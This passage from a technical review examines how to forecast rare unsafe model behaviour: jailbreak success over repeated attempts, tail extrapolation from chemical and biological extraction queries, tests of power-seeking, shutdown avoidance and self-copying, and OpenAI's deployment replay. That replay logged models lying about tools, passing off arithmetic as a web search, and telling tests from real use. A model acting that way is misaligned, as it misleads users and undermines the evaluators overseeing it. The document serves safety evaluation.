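The forecasts for 1,000 attempts are below the shares measured at 100, but the share cannot fall when the same requests get more attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fit is uninformative about larger numbers of attempts. They attribute this to the Beta distribution, because some requests succeed on nearly every attempt and many others rarely do.

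That explanation can't be right for Gemma. Gemma produced about 22 hits in 10,000 samples, spread over 15 requests, so no request can have had more than eight hits in 100. A plain Beta distribution also fits better than their result suggests. When fitted to each model's average hit rate and its share at 100 attempts, it gives shares of 28.6%, 9.3% and 2.1% at ten attempts, compared with measured shares of 27.9%, 9.9% and 2.1%.

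The fitting method is therefore a likely cause. Zhang and colleagues used the method of moments, which matches averages of the rates and their powers, and a few very risky requests can dominate those averages. Feng and colleagues used maximum likelihood, and their preferred formula starts from the measured share, so its forecast can't fall below that share. Still, agreement at three points doesn't show that a Beta distribution describes all the counts or rule out a point mass at zero.

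### A true zero or a very small probability

A run without hits only puts an upper bound on a prompt's probability of producing one, so it can't distinguish zero from a very small value. If the probability is one in 100,000, then 10,000 samples will contain no hits about 90% of the time, compared with 100% of the time if it is zero. A hit would show that the probability is above zero, unless the judge had made a mistake, but the absence of hits hardly favours either possibility.

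The difference greatly affects a forecast. The table below compares two distributions that both match Gemma's average rate of 0.22%. One is a plain Beta distribution. In the other, 73% of requests can never succeed and the rest all have a 0.83% chance of success.

| Attempts per request | Beta(0.28, 127) | 73% at zero, the rest at 0.83% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 15% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 27% |
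| 10,000 | 71% | 27% |

With 100 samples per request, a tester would have little chance of telling them apart.

A request's success probability is also unlikely to be exactly zero when a model samples without truncation, because softmax gives every token some probability. Truncation or an outside filter can make it exactly zero. Otherwise, a point mass at zero represents requests whose success probability is far below $1/N$, and a probability that is far below $1/N$ for $N = 1{,}000$ may not be for $N = 10^9$.

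The measured starting point can be noisy too. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with a new seed and on different hardware, the average hit rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of requests with a hit fell from 15 to 8. The bootstrap is again misleading, because it can remove a request's only hit but can't add one where there were none. In a simulation by the same researchers, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true share in only 4% of datasets.

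A tester can fit the counts with and without a point mass and report both forecasts. If they differ widely, further samples should go to the requests without hits. In the Gemma example, taking 900 more samples of each of those 85 requests would produce first hits on about 31 of them under the plain Beta and about 12 under the fit with a point mass. But that takes 76,500 samples and amounts to directly measuring the share at 1,000 attempts. A tester with access to the model's weights could instead use importance sampling to look for small probabilities among those requests.

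## Forecasting from a test set to deployment scale

A forecast of repeated attempts only covers further sampling of prompts the tester already has. Most prompts that reach a deployed model are new, and some may be riskier than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues estimate how much riskier by extrapolating from the highest per-prompt probabilities of unsafe behaviour in the test set.

### Three deployment risks

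Suppose users send $n$ prompts, $x_1$ to $x_n$, drawn independently from the same distribution as the test prompts. The worst-prompt risk is the largest per-prompt probability among them:

$$\max_{i \le n}\, p(x_i)$$

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one hit when the model answers each prompt once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

The third quantity is the share of prompts whose probability $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, it is the share of prompts that produce the behaviour more often than not. Jones and colleagues call this share the behaviour frequency. It differs from the behaviour rate, which is the average of $p(x)$.

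These risks can differ greatly. If 10,000 prompts each have a 0.1% chance of a hit, the aggregate risk is over 99.99%, but the worst-prompt risk is 0.1% and no prompt exceeds the threshold of 0.5.

### Extending a line through the ten riskiest prompts

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure $p(x)$ for each of $m$ test prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
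3. Take the ten highest scores and give the $i$th highest a survival probability of $i/m$, the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, to those ten points by least squares. The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in $n$ reaches, and convert it back to a probability.

Call that score $Q_\psi(n)$. Its survival probability is $1/n$ by definition, so

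$$-\ln n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

The formula that Jones and colleagues print has $\ln n - b$ in the numerator, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Undoing the two logarithms gives the probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches:

$$Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}, \qquad -\ln Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

The second form is a power law. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln Q_p$ by the same factor.

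For example, a test of 1,000 prompts might find that the top 1% starts at a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. For simplicity, we can draw the line through just those two points. Between them, $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Along the line, it falls by the same factor each time the top fraction becomes ten times smaller.

| Rarity of the prompt | $-\ln p$ | Probability of a hit |
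|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.8 | One in a million |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.2 | One in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Here $a$ is about −5.68 and $b$ about −19.5. With the sign as printed, the forecast for the top 0.01% would be 99.4%.

For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the forecast worst-prompt risk is therefore 1.7%. The tester can also use the line in reverse, starting from a probability threshold and reading off the share of prompts above it. In this example, about one prompt in 2.6 million has a probability above 10%.

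Jones and colleagues calculate aggregate risk by simulation. They draw a probability for each of the $n$ prompts, using the line for the riskiest $1/m$ and the test results for the rest. If the line holds throughout the example, the average aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is about 12%. Roughly nine-tenths of the behaviour rate comes from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts, so a typical test of 1,000 prompts would contain hardly any of them.

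### Why the tail might be straight

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three types as the number of draws grows. One type is the Gumbel distribution, with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$. The chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds $x$ is

$$S(x) = 1 - e^{-\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}.$$

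When $x$ is large, $\epsilon$ is tiny and $1 - e^{-\epsilon} \approx \epsilon$. The log survival is then approximately $-(x-\mu)/\beta$, a straight line in $x$ with slope $-1/\beta$.

The theory allows three types and doesn't determine which one applies to these scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. The loss is an average of $-\ln p$ for the correct text, and drawing more prompts and keeping the best resembles a search for a lower loss. This analogy motivates the double logarithm, but training curves don't determine how risk varies between users' prompts.

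Even if the maximum does approach a Gumbel distribution, the line may bend over the range of a forecast. With normally distributed scores, for instance, the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the log survival function curves steadily downwards. If the scores in the example were normal and matched the same two measured values, the top 0.001% would start at 0.7% instead of 1.7%.

A separate group of dangerous prompts would cause the opposite error. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the trick, in which case the ten highest scores would contain no sign of it. A deployment of 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of including it.

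### Tests on 19 dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to get the information from another model. The researchers removed queries that already contained a keyword from the answer.

Most of the tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the information. A program can calculate this in a single pass through the model, without sampling, even if the probability is far too low to estimate by counting outputs. For the share of prompts whose probability exceeded a threshold, the tests used the probability of the keyword given the earlier words of that sentence, because whole sentences rarely had high probabilities.

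They repeatedly split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the actual worst prompt in the deployment set. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. A simpler baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which amounts to treating $-\ln p$ as log-normal.

The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

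| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-prompt risk was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases, and in 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the reported average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average.

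Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error in forecasts of worst-prompt risk from about 2.0 powers of ten to 1.3, while the error of the log-normal forecasts barely changed.

The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased, but even a perfect line would be too low about 63% of the time. It would forecast the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts exceeds that level is $1-(1-1/n)^n$, or about 63% for large $n$. At 34%, the Gumbel-tail forecasts tend to be too high, which is the more cautious error.

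For the share of queries above a threshold, the test covered only cases where too few queries in the test set exceeded the threshold to estimate the share directly. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the error from 0.8 to 0.38 powers of ten. A developer with one test set can't do this, so the 0.8 for individual forecasts is more relevant.

The aggregate-risk test simulated deployments of up to 500,000 prompts by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries. The simulations can't include rarer prompts than those, so the reference risk they give is slightly too low for the largest deployments.

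Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, a cheap one and a better but more expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the more effective use of a fixed budget in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so over longer ranges, which is what a downward bend in the tail would produce.

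### Counting outputs instead of scoring a sentence

A model can give the same dangerous information in many different sentences. If it has a million equally likely ways to phrase a harmful answer, the probability of any one of them is a millionth of the probability of harm. Ranking prompts by risk using the probability of one fixed sentence could also put them in the wrong order, since one prompt may favour that wording while another gets equally useful information in different words.

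Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries per setting. They drew 100 outputs per query and counted how many contained the keyword, drawing 500 instead where few queries had produced a hit. They excluded any substance for which a query in a first batch of 100 had produced hits at least half the time.

The average error for worst-prompt risk was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten. The main text reports an average absolute error of 0.17 on the probability scale, but the appendix reports 0.12. When the worst prompt was below 50% in the test and above 50% in deployment, the forecasts predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

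This is better evidence about real jailbreaks, but it covers a narrower range of risks. With 100 outputs, the lowest nonzero estimate is 1%, so the test provides no evidence about forecasts that start from probabilities of one in a million. Counting keywords is also a crude measure, since a refusal that mentions the keyword counts as a hit.

As with the riskiest temperature setting, the highest estimates tend to be too high unless the tester draws fresh samples for them. If all 10,000 queries had the same 1% probability, the highest share observed in 100 outputs per query would typically be 6% or 7%. The line depends only on the ten highest estimates, so Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling early from queries that are unlikely to be among them.

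### Tests on ordinary system prompts

None of the misuse tests involved ordinary users. Jones and colleagues also generated about 100,000 system prompts for areas such as sales and medicine. A system prompt is the set of instructions a business gives a model before users talk to it. With each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions that offered two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important data elsewhere. There were 107 questions across these three kinds of action.

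The worst-prompt forecasts had an average absolute error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. When no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. The advantage over the baseline was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

The Gumbel-tail method lost its advantage over the baseline when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure of a system prompt's tendency to misbehave. Its average absolute error was 7 points, compared with 6 for the baseline. The researchers also caution that answers to short multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves on open-ended tasks.

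### How uncertain one forecast is

The method produces a single number with no interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. As a rough guide to how wide the interval would be, if the tail is exactly straight, the best estimate of its slope from the ten highest scores has a relative standard error of about one-third, because only the distances from the tenth score to the nine above it are informative about the slope.

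In the worked example, a change of one standard error in either direction moves the forecast for the top 0.001% from 1.7% to 0.2% or 6.5%. Two standard errors give a range of 0.01% to 16%. These ranges assume that the tester knows the score at the top 1% exactly and that the tail continues in a straight line, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Using 50 points instead of ten would reduce the relative standard error to about 14%. But in a test of 1,000 prompts, those 50 points cover the top 5%, where the distribution may not yet resemble its extreme tail. Testing 10,000 prompts and using the top 50 would give the same standard error and reduce this mismatch, because the points would cover only the top 0.5%.

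The outcome would vary even if the tester knew the line exactly. With the example's line, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have a probability between 0.7% and 8.8% in 90% of deployments.

Jones and colleagues forecast over at most three powers of ten because checking the forecasts required generating the deployment prompts. They argue that reaching billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six powers of ten, twice the longest range they tested, and any bend in the tail can cause a larger error over that distance.

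### Forecasting judged harm

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with a judge's decision, using importance sampling to estimate each prompt's probability of a harmful reply. They don't extend a line. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

They tested this on the 7,725 rewrites of harmful requests described earlier, 25 for each of 309 requests. A random 30% served as the test set and the other 70% as the deployment set. The forecasts matched the results on the deployment set well at different thresholds.

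This is a fairly easy test because the split was by rewrite rather than by request. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a request land on the deployment side is $0.7^{25}$, or about one in 7,500, so every request almost certainly appeared on both sides. The result shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests. Putting all 25 rewrites of a request on the same side would test whether the method also works for new requests.

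The deployment set was also only 2.3 times the size of the test set, so the forecast required little extrapolation beyond the observed range. The formula can't extrapolate far. If one of about 2,300 test prompts exceeds the threshold, the forecast probability that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed it is 35%, but if none does, the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts.

Both sets of estimates came from importance sampling too. If the proposal model misses some kinds of harmful reply, both sets would contain errors, and the forecast could still match.

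A tester could combine the two methods by estimating judged harm with importance sampling and then fitting the Gumbel line to the ten highest estimates. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve the Gumbel-tail forecasts in this way, but they didn't test the combination.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already serves a model can take test prompts from its users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI draws random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, along with everything that came before them, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model labels these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share with each label is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model to check the forecast.

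When prompts are plentiful, the most precise way to estimate the behaviour rate is to sample one response per prompt. This doesn't require per-prompt probabilities or any assumption about the tail, but it can only measure behaviour common enough to appear in the samples.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Before the analysis, an automated process removed account identifiers and identifiable information. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

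The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories before its release. They later revised the forecasts to reflect a more realistic pipeline, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The table shows six of these categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
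| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a web search. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied.

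### Replay against simpler guesses

For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model predicts rates about as well as replay does. The published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with the observed rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. Both correlations are high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others. The correlation of 0.91 that Williams and colleagues report for replay across three releases is probably high largely for the same reason.

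In their registered comparison, replay was closer than the no-change guess in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$). Where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most want to know about these changes, but nobody can identify them before release. Selecting these categories also favours replay, because the no-change guess was wrong in all of them.

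Replay was more useful for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, replay got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16. Among the 13 cases where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was right in 12 and the existing tests in 7. Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremism, where they found no violations for any model and so couldn't detect a change.

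The direction of a change in rate between two models may be easier to predict than the rate itself, because both models go through the same replay. A flaw that halves every measured rate would make the forecast rates wrong but would not change which model has the higher rate.

Replay could also reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each traditional test.

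### When the users or the setup change

A replay forecast can fail because users change or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The users were the same in the replay and the deployment, so any difference from the observed rates came from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

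They suspect that most of the setup error came from generating replies with a different system from the one that served users, and say they have since fixed this. Tool use is harder to reproduce because a web search or a command can return something different later. For coding agents, they had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time and records of earlier tool calls. This access made the simulation realistic enough that a GPT-5.4-based classifier mistook it for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

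The small effect of changing users is encouraging, but it was measured across successive versions of one product, released months apart. A new tool or a much more capable model could attract different requests. Replay also keeps the earlier replies from the old model and generates only the next one, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model over a long conversation. In preliminary tests, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

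A change in users affects the three deployment risks differently. If every kind of risky prompt in the worked example became three times as common, the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts would rise from 12% to about 33%. The forecast worst-prompt risk would only double, from 1.7% to 3.4%, because tripling the share of risky prompts affects it as much as tripling $n$ would. A new jailbreak could raise the worst-prompt risk to nearly 100%, and extrapolating from older prompts would not predict this. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies.

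### Rates too low for replay

OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 300,000 messages would contain 1.5 instances on average, and none 22% of the time. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million messages.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of about 700,000 real replies, a type must occur at a rate of about 0.003%, which gives 20 expected cases, to have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. The audit found no new types in GPT-5.4's traffic. The only evidence that it would detect one is that it found calculator hacking when the researchers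 applied it retrospectively to a replay of GPT-5.1.

To estimate lower rates, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely and reweighting the results, but they haven't tested this. A developer could also measure per-prompt probabilities on replayed conversations and fit a Gumbel line to the highest ones. The fit would then be based on realistic prompts, but its forecasts would still depend on the tail staying straight and users' behaviour staying the same.

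### Replay without private data

Outside testers don't have a developer's conversation logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that these testers also need realistic prompts, because handwritten ones can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error across three models was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

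Those results are for OpenAI's own models, and WildChat's users were talking to earlier versions of ChatGPT, so the data may be less representative of people who use another developer's model. A sample of 100,000 conversations also can't show much about rare behaviour, since finding no cases in a category would still leave a 95% upper bound of 0.003% on its rate.
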